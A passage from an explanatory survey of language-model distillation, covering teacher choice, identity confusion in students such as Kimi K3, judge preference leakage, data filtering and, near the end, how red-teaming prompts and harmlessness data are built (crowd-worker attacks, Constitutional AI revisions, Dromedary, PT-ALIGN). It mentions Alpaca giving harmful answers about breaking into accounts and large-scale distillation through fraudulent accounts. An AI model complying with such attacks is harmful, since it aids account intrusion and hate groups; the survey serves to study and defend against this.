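A confident tone does not raise scores on these tests, so the first three rows show a real gain in ability. The last row shows no gain, perhaps because step-by-step reasoning does not help a model that lacks the specialised knowledge. However, all three models scored so low on this test that it hardly measures any difference between them.

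The gain also took a lot of data. The project's first student, trained on 17,000 examples, scored 14.3 on AIME 2024, about the same as untuned Qwen (15.0). Later versions scored 29.3 with 114,000 examples, 60.7 with a million and 69.0 with 1.2 million. Guha and colleagues also improved the questions and changed the teacher along the way, so dataset size does not explain the whole rise. Other projects, such as S1 and LIMO, used only about a thousand carefully chosen hard problems, which suggests that strong base models already have some of the ability.

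These results refute the simple claim that imitation copies style and not ability, but they are consistent with Gudibande and colleagues' conclusion that students could catch up only with a huge amount of imitation data or a better base model. The reasoning students had both. If DeepSeek's examples averaged 2,000 tokens, they came to 1.6 billion tokens, over ten times the largest set of ChatGPT conversations, and the 7-billion-parameter student started from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. The data also concentrated on subjects where working through steps helps. The original argument still largely holds for a student trained on ordinary chat answers, which will copy its teacher's style well before it matches its knowledge, and a preference test will not reveal the difference.

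### Inheritance that a reader can see

If students learn style so readily, many of the teacher's habits should be visible in their text. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, because text-davinci-003's answers were short. Gudibande and colleagues found that students trained on more ChatGPT data wrote less toxic text, because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does.

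A student's factual error counts as inherited only if the teacher makes it too, and Alpaca's mistake about Tanzania could well be its own. A teacher's errors and opinions presumably pass to the student, because training applies the same loss to them as to any other text. Gudibande and colleagues list weaknesses and biases among the things that students inherit, but their measurements cover style and toxicity, not particular errors or opinions.

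Similar answers are also easy to mistake for inheritance. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a classifier to recognise which model had written a response, then tested it on responses from a model that was not in its training data. It attributed 82.8% of the responses from xAI's Grok to ChatGPT, and tended to attribute Claude's and Gemini's responses to ChatGPT too. Some of these models may have been trained on ChatGPT's text, deliberately or because so much of it is on the web. But companies also tune their assistants to respond in similar ways, and the classifier had to choose one of the models it was trained on, even if the response had no connection to any of them.

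### Students that give the wrong name

Most strikingly, a student can introduce itself as another model, which *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) calls identity confusion. In one of the paper's examples, Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to tell a user that OpenAI had developed it. iFlytek blamed a common dataset that contained links to OpenAI.

*Some models don't identify with their official name* surveyed 102 models with 56 calls each, including questions like "What is your name?" in English and Chinese. At least 36 named another model at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so in 77% of its calls. Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, did so in 39% and introduced itself as Anthropic's Claude in response to "hi". Claude Sonnet 4.6 also said, in Chinese, that it was ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another. Anthropic is unlikely to have used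 DeepSeek as a teacher, so a wrong name is not enough to identify a model's teacher.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Then, in July 2026, users reported that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, called itself Claude, and US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Claude. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the officials' accusation.

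*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, from the MATS research programme, tests how far the resemblance goes. On 17 July, with no instructions from a developer, Kimi K3 called itself Claude in four of ten runs and Kimi in the other six. With so few runs, the true rate of calling itself Claude could have been anywhere from about 17% to 69%. None of the six other models tested gave a wrong name in this way. Three days later Kimi K3 no longer called itself Claude, and the MATS researchers suspect that Moonshot had changed something on its servers.

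A parallel study by Ryan Greenblatt, which the MATS researchers summarise, found the same behaviour, but most of the wrong names came from one phrasing of the question. When Greenblatt supplied the start of Kimi K3's reply, the model completed it with dated version names such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". Real Claude models never call themselves by these names, so Kimi K3 can't have learned to use them just by copying Claude's introductions.

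If Kimi K3 had taken over Claude's style along with its name, the two should share stock phrases. The MATS researchers counted some in responses to scenarios that tempt a model to lie. They also tested GLM 5.2, another Chinese model that users had reported calling itself Claude, with and without the instruction "You are Claude":

| Share of responses with | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.2 | GLM 5.2 as "Claude" |
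|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I want to be direct with you" or similar | 88% | 0% | 11% | 12% | 42% |
| "genuinely" | 92% | 37% | 56% | 28% | 69% |
| "I appreciate" | 1% | 0% | 21% | 11% | 61% |
| A long dash | 0% | 92% | 95% | 54% | 93% |

Kimi K3 rarely uses Claude's most distinctive phrase, and its punctuation is like GPT-5.2's. All three models were almost never deceptive, so deception does not help tell them apart. Kimi K3 matched Claude on seven of eight personality measures, but GLM came almost as close. The table is only exploratory because the researchers picked the phrases by hand, but its results do not look like those of a student trained mainly on Claude's answers.

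When told that it was Claude, GLM used several of these phrases more often, including some that the real Claude hardly uses in these scenarios. It seems to have learned a caricature of Claude, possibly from web text by or about Claude. It also answered politically sensitive questions about China openly 85% of the time as "Claude", compared with 17% by default. Other instructions that implied a Western developer had much the same effect on these answers, so GLM may have been reacting more to the developer's supposed country than to Claude itself.

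There is fairly strong evidence that Kimi K3's training data contained a lot of text by or about Claude. The evidence that Claude was its teacher, meaning that Claude wrote its training answers, comes mostly from Anthropic's account records. A developer who trained on Claude's answers could have replaced "Claude" with "Kimi" throughout the data, so the absence of Claude's name would also be weak evidence about who the teacher was.

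### Identifying the teacher from the student's text

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tried to identify teachers in a setting where they knew the answer. They trained copies of GPT-2 on responses from five open models: two sizes of Llama 3, two Mistral models and Gemma 2. The tasks were summarising texts, answering questions and following Alpaca's instructions. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

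Two obvious methods of identifying a student's teacher failed. One picked the model whose responses were most similar to the student's, and the other picked the model to which the student's text was most predictable. Summaries by Gemma's own student, for instance, were much less predictable to Gemma than to other models. A small student writes clumsily, which may obscure its resemblance to any teacher.

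Patterns of grammar worked better. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech and looked for common sequences of four. "The rapid growth of" and "a serious lack of" have no word in common except "of", but both are article, adjective, noun, preposition. A simple classifier learned which sequences each teacher favours and was then tested on the students' text:

| Features | CNN/Daily Mail summaries | PubMed summaries | CommonsenseQA | Alpaca |
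|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar patterns | 60% | 71% | 69% | 55% |
| Runs of one to four words | 58% | 68% | 56% | 56% |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures for some of these. Classifiers using grammar patterns were the most accurate on six of the seven datasets, but those using runs of words were often close behind and did slightly better on Alpaca's instructions. Specific wording therefore also helps identify the teacher, as long as a classifier can learn which words matter instead of measuring overall similarity.

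An accuracy of 55% on ordinary instructions is well above chance but much too low to support an accusation that a model was trained on a particular teacher's answers. The classifier also chooses among only five candidates, and the true teacher is always one of them. Wadhwa and colleagues expect the task to be harder when the student has had further tuning or several teachers, or when the candidates are similar, and all three usually apply to commercial models.

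*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that also uses the student's base model, to separate habits the student already had from those it gained in training. The researchers cut all the teachers' responses to 2,048 tokens, because otherwise length alone could identify a teacher. They tried the method on real models, including DeepSeek's six students. But an outsider can use the method only if the developer has released the base model.

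### Judges that favour their own students

The traits students visibly inherit from a teacher also distort the tests developers use to compare students. The judge in these tests is often another language model, and the same few models also serve as teachers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked in *Preference Leakage* whether a judge favours students that learned from its answers.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate student on each set of answers. Each teacher then judged the students in pairs. Let W(i, j) be the win rate that teacher j gives to the student of teacher i, and let A(i) be the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j). The preference leakage score for the two teachers is

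½ × [ (W(i, i) − A(i)) / A(i) + (W(j, j) − A(j)) / A(j) ]

Suppose each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other's student 40%. Both averages are 50%, each student gets a fifth more than its average from its own teacher, and the score is 20%. If the two teachers agree, the score is 0. These are the scores for two different base models, averaged over two benchmarks:

| Teachers, also acting as judges | Students based on Mistral 7B | Students based on Qwen 2.5 14B |
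|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect is large only in scores that involve Gemini. Neither GPT-4o nor Llama favours its own student over the other's, apparently because their preferences are so similar. The score also can't distinguish bias from a difference in standards of quality, because a teacher whose standards favour short answers will both write them and rate them highly.

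Li, Sun and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on pairs of responses that people had already judged. One response in each pair came from a model they count as a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4's rate of wrongly picking the student was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly picking the other model, so at least part of its preference for its students is a mistake by human standards.

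The preference also appears when the judge is a model related to the teacher. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with the teachers as judges, 8.9% with the closely related GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 2.8% with older related models. It was also high, at about 20%, when the training answers came from a student of the judge, so the preference can persist through two rounds of distillation. The training method also affects the score, which was 5.2% when the teachers only chose between pairs of responses instead of writing them.

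The judges don't seem to recognise their own students, since they did about as well as chance when asked whether a response came from one. But a small classifier could identify which of the three students wrote a response 82.4% of the time, so the text does contain traces of the teachers.

To find out which marks matter, Li, Sun and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses while trying to keep their meaning. Changing the style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%, and changing the format cut it to 9.8%. The argument about imitation lacked this kind of test, which varies form separately from content. Form accounts for a good part of the preference, at least for these judges. The preference was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and stronger on writing and programming.

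Rewriting does not reliably remove the bias, however. On the pairs with human ratings, paraphrasing the responses raised GPT-4's bias slightly, to 18.7 points. Warning GPT-4 about the problem did not help either (18.3). The best method tested measured the judge's bias on a separate set of examples and corrected its scores accordingly, which reduced the bias to 7.3 points.

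## Choosing the teacher and checking its answers

Developers often choose the model with the best benchmark scores as the teacher, but those scores measure only the model's own ability. The student also has to be able to learn easily from the teacher's responses, and the developer needs the right to train on them.

### Strong models that teach badly

In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested 20 teachers on five base models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. In the main experiment, each teacher answered the same 100,000 Magpie prompts, and the researchers trained every base model on each set of answers. They averaged the students' scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder requests.

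Within a model family, the larger model was often the worse teacher. Gemma 2 9B taught almost all the students better than Gemma 2 27B did, and Llama 3.1 70B was a better teacher than Llama 3.1 405B. The two best teachers overall were Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 72B, so being large did not in itself make a model a worse teacher.

A second experiment used 100,000 prompts from mixed sources and a 4-billion-parameter Llama student:

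| Teacher | Student's average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 16.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.9 |
| GPT-4 | 5.7 |

Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 came last because its responses were shorter and the judge gave longer ones higher scores. GPT-4 also came last on the length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval 2, so the adjustment may not fully work. Either way, a teacher's ranking in these tests depends partly on how the judge scores its style.

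### The compatibility score

Xu and colleagues attribute the results to compatibility between teacher and student, and compare a very large teacher to a college textbook in a primary school. They point out that students learned relatively well from teachers in their own model family. Gemma 2 2B did best when trained on responses from its own instruction-tuned version, although a developer who already had that version would not need to train another.

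To predict which teacher will work best without training a student on each one, they propose the compatibility-adjusted reward:

CAR = r / (1 + β · L)

Here r is the average rating that a reward model, trained to predict human preferences, gives to the teacher's responses. L is the untuned student's average loss on those responses, which is high when the student assigns them low probability. The weight β, set to 3 in the paper, controls how much a high loss lowers the score. Suppose one teacher's responses have a rating of 10 and a loss of 1.0, and another's have a rating of 9 and a loss of 0.8. The scores are 10/4 = 2.5 and 9/3.4 = 2.65, so the second teacher scores higher despite its lower rating.

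The teachers' ranking by this score had an average correlation of 0.889 with their ranking by the students' actual results, where 1 is a perfect match. The same reward model's ratings alone reached 0.871, so adding compatibility improved the prediction only slightly. The choice of reward model mattered far more, since ratings from another one reached only 0.566. The experiments show fairly clearly that a larger teacher is not always better for a small student, but they give weaker evidence that compatibility is the reason.

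### When the stronger teacher wins

*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) reports a case where the stronger teacher was much better. The student, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, was trained to write proofs that Rust programs meet their specifications. The tool Verus checks each proof mechanically. The student trained first on 6.9 million synthetic programs with verified proofs, then on a much smaller set of worked examples from a teacher, which included the teacher's reasoning and corrections of failed attempts.

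Trained on 4,557 examples from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the student solved 39% of 560 tasks from real software systems, counting a task as solved if any of 100 attempts passed. Trained on examples from o4-mini, a lightweight OpenAI model, it solved 15%, the same as without any teacher's worked examples, so o4-mini's data apparently added nothing. Sonnet itself solved 46% of the tasks, and o4-mini solved 15%.

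The comparison does not isolate the effect of the teacher's ability. The researchers kept only runs that ended in a verified proof, so a weaker teacher would probably have supplied fewer and easier examples. They do not report how many examples o4-mini supplied. They also found Sonnet's logs unusually informative about its reasoning, which may have helped the student independently of Sonnet's skill.

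Neither group tested why the two results differ, but plausibly a teacher has to be good enough to do the task, and beyond that its fit with the student matters more. Nearly all of Xu and colleagues' teachers could write a decent reply to an everyday request, so extra ability added little that a small student could learn or a judge would detect. A proof either passes or fails, and most of o4-mini's failed. The proof-writing student was also much larger and already good at the subject, so it could probably learn from more difficult responses.

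The subject alone does not explain the difference. Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher of mathematics, code and science than DeepSeek-R1, even though it scored lower, but both teachers were strong reasoners. Fit also seems to have mattered in the proof experiment. Training on Sonnet's examples reduced the student's first-attempt success on small algorithmic proofs from 57% to 18%. With 100 attempts, success fell only from 79% to 75%, so the student still had the ability but used it less reliably.

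### One teacher or several

A single teacher gives the student a consistent voice and a consistent approach to sensitive requests. It also makes inherited habits easier to trace, because a developer who finds an odd one in the student knows which model to examine.

A single teacher tends to repeat its mistakes. If it gets the capital of Tanzania wrong, every answer on the subject is likely to contain the same error. Splitting the prompts among five equally accurate teachers would make the errors less uniform but no less frequent. To catch errors, a developer has to compare several answers to the same prompt. If two teachers are each wrong on 10% of prompts, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1%. Real models share much of their training text and sometimes train on each other's outputs, so the true figure is probably higher.

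Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Find Your Optimal Teacher*, use several teachers for a different reason, which is to find the best fit for each prompt. Their method, PerSyn, scores a response by

r = (1 − α) · quality + α · learnability

where α is 0.4. Learnability is the average log-probability that the student assigns to the tokens of the response. Quality is a reward model's rating or, in mathematics, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

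Having 20 teachers each answer 100,000 prompts would take two million responses. PerSyn has all the teachers answer only the same 2,500 prompts and trains a small router model to predict which teacher's response would score highest. The router then sends each remaining prompt to one teacher, which brings the total to just under 150,000 responses.

Zhang and colleagues used 19 teachers for general instructions and 15 for mathematics. These are the students' average scores on six tests, three of each kind:

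| Student | Strongest teacher | One teacher chosen by CAR | PerSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 28.5 | 32.8 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.8 | 49.2 | 50.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 28.5 | 31.4 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 55.4 | 57.2 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4 | 33.0 | 34.8 |

Choosing one suitable teacher achieved about half to three quarters of PerSyn's gain over the strongest teacher. A developer who wants to trace the student's habits therefore loses only one or two points by using a single suitable teacher.

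The mathematics results also support choosing a teacher first for sufficient ability and then for its fit with the student. On a set of competition problems, the smallest Qwen student scored 15.2 with the strongest teacher and 24.0 with the one chosen by CAR. The gap was much smaller for the largest of the three Qwen students, which scored 56.4 and 58.1. Students trained on the strongest teacher's long chains of reasoning often repeated themselves without reaching an answer. The router still sent some hard problems to teachers that write long chains. When Zhang and colleagues gave those problems to a model that writes shorter solutions, it solved only 7.4% of them, and the student's average score fell by 1.3%.

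### Training the teacher for the student

A developer can also change the teacher to suit the student. Li, Yu and Xiong (2024), in *Montessori-Instruct*, started with an ordinary Self-Instruct loop, in which Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote both the instructions and the responses. They then measured how much each example helped the student:

influence = loss before − loss after

An example's influence is the drop in the student's loss on a fixed reference set after one training step on that example. If the loss falls from 1.200 to 1.198, the influence is +0.002 and the example helped.

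Li, Yu and Xiong measured 10,000 examples this way and built 6,792 pairs of instructions, each with one that helped and one that harmed. They trained the teacher on these pairs to favour the helpful kind, then had it write 10,000 new examples. The new instructions included fewer simple requests to translate or summarise and more specific writing tasks.

The table shows the results for the Llama 3 8B base model. The first column of scores is the win rate against the unchanged teacher's student, which scores 50% by definition.

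| Teacher | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | MT-bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, unchanged | 50.0% | 6.49 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o | 55.0% | 5.92 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, after one round | 54.9% | 6.90 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, after two rounds | 56.8% | 7.09 | 60.1 |

After two rounds, the small teacher did better than GPT-4o on all three tests. On AlpacaEval 2 the lead was under two points, and with a 1.1-billion-parameter student it was only half a point (54.5% against 54.0%).

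A stronger model still helped indirectly, because the reference set consisted of GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's prompts. An example counted as helpful if it made the student better at predicting GPT-4's text. The method may also tailor data to the student less than its name suggests. Data from a teacher trained for the 1.1-billion-parameter student also improved four larger students, so the teacher may have learned to write better prompts in general.

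### Three ways to check an answer

Even a well-chosen teacher makes mistakes, and the student will learn from any that the developer doesn't remove.

The most reliable check compares the response with a reference answer or runs it through a checking program, as Verus does for proofs. In the proof project, the models generated 14.7 million distinct programs, of which Verus accepted 7.7 million. But a program can pass such a check without doing what the developer wants. The researchers had to exclude programs with altered specifications, extra assumptions or infinite loops. Those with infinite loops presumably passed because a program that never finishes can't return a wrong result. Similarly, a response to a math problem can reach the correct final number through faulty reasoning. Comparison with a reference answer is also impossible for tasks that don't have one, such as writing a letter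 of condolence.

A developer can check the teacher without reference answers by asking it the same question several times and keeping the most common answer. If there are two possible answers and the teacher is right 60% of the time, the majority of five independent samples is right 68% of the time. If the teacher is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy. Voting removes occasional mistakes but keeps errors that the teacher makes consistently, which are the ones the student is most likely to inherit.

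The third option is a judge model that rates each response. It works for any prompt, including open-ended ones, so developers use it widely.

### Keeping a sixth of Alpaca

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of a judge as a filter. They had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every response in Alpaca's data from 0 to 5, and kept the 9,229 of 52,002 examples that scored at least 4.5. They trained LLaMA on this subset with the same settings as Alpaca.

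Three people compared the 13-billion-parameter models on 160 prompts. By majority vote, the model trained on the filtered data won 63, lost 33 and tied 64. GPT-4, the main judge, also preferred it on all four sets of test prompts. Models trained on 9,000 random examples did worse, so the gain came from the choice of examples and not just from using fewer. A looser cutoff of 4.0 kept 39,000 examples and gave about the same results as the full data.

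The filtered data did not give the student more knowledge. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.8 with the filtered data and 40.9 with the full dataset. Its scores on the other three benchmarks changed by less than a point. This fits the argument that instruction data mostly changes how a model answers.

The filter also removed a larger share of the coding examples (88%) than of the data overall (82%), leaving only 85 coding examples. The student was weaker at coding than at other skills, which Chen, Li and colleagues attribute to this imbalance. A filter that rates each example separately doesn't account for how many examples remain on each subject, so it can undo some of the coverage that the prompt generation was meant to provide.

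### What a judge shares with the teacher

In this experiment, one OpenAI model wrote the responses, a second filtered them, and a third was the main judge of the students. If these models make the same factual error, the filter keeps it and the judge may score it highly. They may also be biased towards the same style. Li, Sun and colleagues found that judges favour students trained on the outputs of related models, as well as students trained on the judges' own outputs.

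Filtering removes fewer wrong responses when the judge shares the teacher's errors. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the responses are wrong, and the judge rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. About 5% of the remaining responses are then wrong. If the judge shares half of the teacher's errors and never catches those, but still rejects 80% of the others, about 14% are wrong. Filtering still helps, but most of the remaining errors are ones the two models share.

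Using a judge from another developer is therefore safer. Chen, Li and colleagues repeated the filtering with Anthropic's Claude 2, and the student beat the one trained on the full data on three of the four test sets. The human votes also suggest that much of the benefit is real. But Claude 2 gave only whole-number scores while ChatGPT used half points, so the same cut-off is not equivalent across judges. *T-SHIRT* (2025) criticises fixed cut-offs more generally because they ignore how robust a model's quality scores are.

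A filter probably helps more by removing bad answers than by finding the best ones. Xu and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. Their Llama student scored 13.9 when trained on the top-ranked responses, 13.8 when trained on ordinary samples and 12.0 when trained on the bottom-ranked ones.

### Selecting from millions of examples

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, asked whether automatic selection still works with much larger collections. They chose 10,000 examples for each of seven tests, first from 200,000 candidates and then from 5.8 million. A larger pool should contain better examples, but several methods did worse with it:

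| Selection method | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Examples the base model finds most surprising | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Examples where the prompt helps least in predicting the response | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Examples most similar to the target task (RDS+) | 46.4 | 50.5 |

RDS+ compares the base model's internal representations of the candidates with those of a few sample questions and answers for the task. It doesn't check whether the responses are correct, and part of its advantage comes from having samples that show in advance what the test will look like. When choosing hundreds of thousands of examples or more, it beat random selection by about two points on average.

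Ivison and colleagues show that a selection method that looks good on a small dataset can do worse than random choice on a large one. They did not test a judge like the one in AlpaGasus, so their results do not contradict it. Careful selection can still greatly reduce the amount of training. In *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026), a student trained on 70,000 of 2 million examples scored 0.71% higher than one trained on all of them.

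### Permission to use the answers

US AI companies' terms generally forbid customers from using model outputs to train competing models. Licences for models with downloadable weights are often more permissive. For example, DeepSeek's R1 licence allows distillation, and Meta's Llama 3.1 licence allows it if the new model's name begins with "Llama".

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through 16 million exchanges. It called distillation itself legitimate but said the companies had broken its terms and regional restrictions. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, based on evidence such as IP addresses and account metadata, which outsiders can't check. OpenAI made similar accusations, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

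In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused the same companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026). The agencies say the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

If these accounts are right, the campaigns went far beyond seed expansion. The reported 16 million exchanges are about 300 times the number of examples in Alpaca's dataset, and the prompts targeted coding, tool use and step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and such grades can serve as rewards for reinforcement learning.

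The agencies advise US companies to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. A developer who trains on a model without permission may therefore get worse answers than other customers, with no obvious sign in the text.

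## Red-teaming prompts and harmlessness data

A student learns a teacher's behavior only from prompts that elicit it. If the dataset contains few dangerous requests, the student has little chance to learn how the teacher declines them. Developers therefore collect red-teaming prompts, which people or models write to elicit bad responses from a model. Harmlessness data consists of these and other sensitive prompts, each paired with the response a safe assistant should give.

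### Why ordinary seeds produce few dangerous requests

The 175 Self-Instruct seeds are mostly ordinary tasks, and the loop generates similar ones. If one generated prompt in 1,000 asked for help with something harmful, a set of 52,000 would contain 52 such prompts, or about five for each of ten kinds of harm. Filters can remove even these, as Evol-Instruct's rule against short responses containing "sorry" probably did.

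Alpaca sometimes gave harmful answers where its teacher, text-davinci-003, did not. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) compares several models' answers to a question about getting into other people's online accounts. Text-davinci-003 declined and mentioned the legal penalties, while Alpaca listed several methods. When asked how to join a white supremacist group, text-davinci-003 advised against it and Alpaca gave directions.

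Those two examples were hand-picked, but a multiple-choice test gives a similar result. The model has to pick the better of two responses. On the questions about harm, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 71%, an Alpaca version of it 76% and ChatGPT 95%. Gudibande and colleagues did find that students of ChatGPT became less toxic as they learned to decline requests, but their data included conversations with real users, who probably make many more offensive requests than Self-Instruct generates.

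### Paying people to attack a model

The best-known collection of human-written attacks comes from Anthropic. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) hired 324 crowd workers in the United States to "make the AI behave badly". The workers carried out 38,961 attacks, each a conversation that usually lasted one to four turns. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations.

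Before each attack, the worker wrote a short description of the plan. Ganguli and colleagues listed some example topics but let workers choose their own, and asked them to be creative, keep to one topic per attack and avoid obvious profanity. At every turn the worker saw two responses and picked the more harmful one. This doubled the chance of catching a bad response and produced pairs for training a preference model, which scores how harmless a response is. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The researchers did not define "harmful", so the labels reflect the workers' own judgement.

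The workers did not know which of twelve models they were attacking. The models came in three sizes, each with four levels of protection, from a plain language model to one trained with reinforcement learning to be helpful and harmless. Nearly half of the attacks (17,739) targeted one 52-billion-parameter model whose only protection was a prompt with examples of good behaviour, because Anthropic needed those conversations to train its preference model. Attacks that worked on that model may not be the most useful ones for training a current assistant.

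Coverage is a bigger problem. About 50 people wrote some 80% of the attacks, so the collection repeats their ideas much as Self-Instruct repeats those of one research group. Ganguli and colleagues encouraged workers to choose topics within their own tolerance for risk. This was meant to protect them, but it probably left the most disturbing subjects underrepresented. Ganguli and colleagues also did not know what expertise the workers had, and a request that only a chemist would think to make is unlikely to appear often.

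### Adding model-written attacks

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a model to expand this kind of data in *Constitutional AI*. They took 42,496 human-written prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming experiments and generated another 140,335 by showing a base model a few examples. The resulting 182,831 prompts included more than three machine-written ones for every human-written one. They generated 491,142 more for a later reinforcement learning stage, which reduced the human-written share to about 6%.

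This step resembles seed expansion, but the seeds are tens of thousands of attacks instead of 175 tasks. Using a base model also matters, because it will extend a list of harmful requests as readily as a list of recipes, while an assistant trained to be harmless may refuse.

The responses came from a different model, which Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. It tended to comply with harmful requests, so Bai and colleagues had it correct itself:

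1. The model answers the red-teaming prompt.
2. It receives an instruction to point out what is harmful in its answer, based on one of 16 written principles drawn at random.
3. It rewrites the answer to remove the harm.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, with a new principle each time, until there are four revisions.

In one of the paper's examples, the model first helps a user get into a neighbour's wifi, then criticises this as an invasion of privacy, and finally revises its answer to advise against it. A base model then trained on all the revisions but not the critiques. It also trained on two of the helpful model's answers to each of 135,296 ordinary prompts, so that it would stay useful.

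The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Later revisions raised the harmlessness score further, but each one lowered the helpfulness score. Large models did about as well when prompted to rewrite the answer without critiquing it first. Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were generally less harmful than the originals.

### Dromedary's twenty question types

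Sun and colleagues tried to red-team without human-written attacks. They used the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model for every step of building their assistant, Dromedary. The base model generated 267,597 prompts with ordinary Self-Instruct and another 99,121 with an extension called Topic-Guided Red-Teaming Self-Instruct.

The extension starts with 20 question types, each with one example topic and question. For each type, LLaMA lists ten topics at a time, none longer than three words, and a script removes duplicates. LLaMA then receives 20 pairs of a topic and a type, with a request for 20 instructions that a machine-learning model can't answer or will get wrong. It answers each instruction with 16 rules and a few worked examples in its prompt, first writing "internal thoughts" that name the relevant rules, such as admitting ignorance, and then the response. After filtering, 67,250 (68%)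 of the answered prompts remain. The training data leaves out the rules and the internal thoughts, so the student has to behave well without them.

Despite the name, very few of these look like attacks. The types fall roughly into three groups:

| Group | Some of the types | A seed question |
|---|---|---|
| Things the model can't know | Future events, real-time information, the user's own situation | Who will win the presidential election in 2028? |
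| Things it may get wrong | Science, history, law, famous people | What is the chemical formula of water? |
| Values and culture | Personal beliefs, ethical dilemmas, unspoken customs | What is the most important thing in life? |

None of the 20 seed questions asks for help with causing harm. The closest asks what to do when you see someone stealing from a shop. If a red-teaming prompt is one written to draw a bad response, the election question qualifies, since a confident prediction would be a bad response, but the question about the formula of water hardly does. So most of the 67,250 pairs are better described as training in honesty than as harmlessness data, and counting them as examples of handling dangerous requests would badly overestimate the coverage. On these prompts, LLaMA relied heavily on the rules about reciting knowledge and giving balanced perspectives, which fits this reading.

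Oddly, Dromedary improved most on questions about harm. It scored 91% on these in the multiple-choice test, up from LLaMA's 71%, but only 74% on questions about honesty, up from 72%. It did give truthful answers more often on TruthfulQA, at 72% against 57%. The prompt for every response included a rule, the first of 16, telling the model to discourage illegal or harmful activity, so the student may have picked up a general attitude against harm from it. But Sun and colleagues did not test the rules separately, and the multiple-choice test only required choosing the better of two responses, which is easier than writing one.

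The training did not fully work, even on questions close to its seeds. When users asked about the weather in New York, Dromedary gave facts about the city's population instead of saying that it had no live data. It also invented a birth year and a professorship for Zhiqing Sun, the paper's first author, although one of the worked examples showed how to admit ignorance about Sun.

### Starting from kinds of harm

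A more direct approach is to start with the harms. In *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs*, Xu, Nan and colleagues (2025) took ten categories, including fraud, hate speech, malware and privacy violations, from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. A model without safety training split each category into ten topics and wrote many instructions per topic, guided by ten seeds from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, one for each category. The pipeline, PT-ALIGN, broadly follows Self-Instruct and ended with 16,020 instructions, or about 160 per topic if they are evenly spread.

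PT-ALIGN pairs every instruction with a safe response and a deliberately toxic one. The same model writes both, under two opposite sets of instructions. Call the tokens of the safe response s₁, s₂ and so on, and those of the toxic response t₁, t₂ and so on. Apart from a constant factor, the loss is

L = − Σⱼ log p(sⱼ | x, s₁, …, sⱼ₋₁) − 0.4 × Σⱼ log(1 − p(tⱼ | x, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁))

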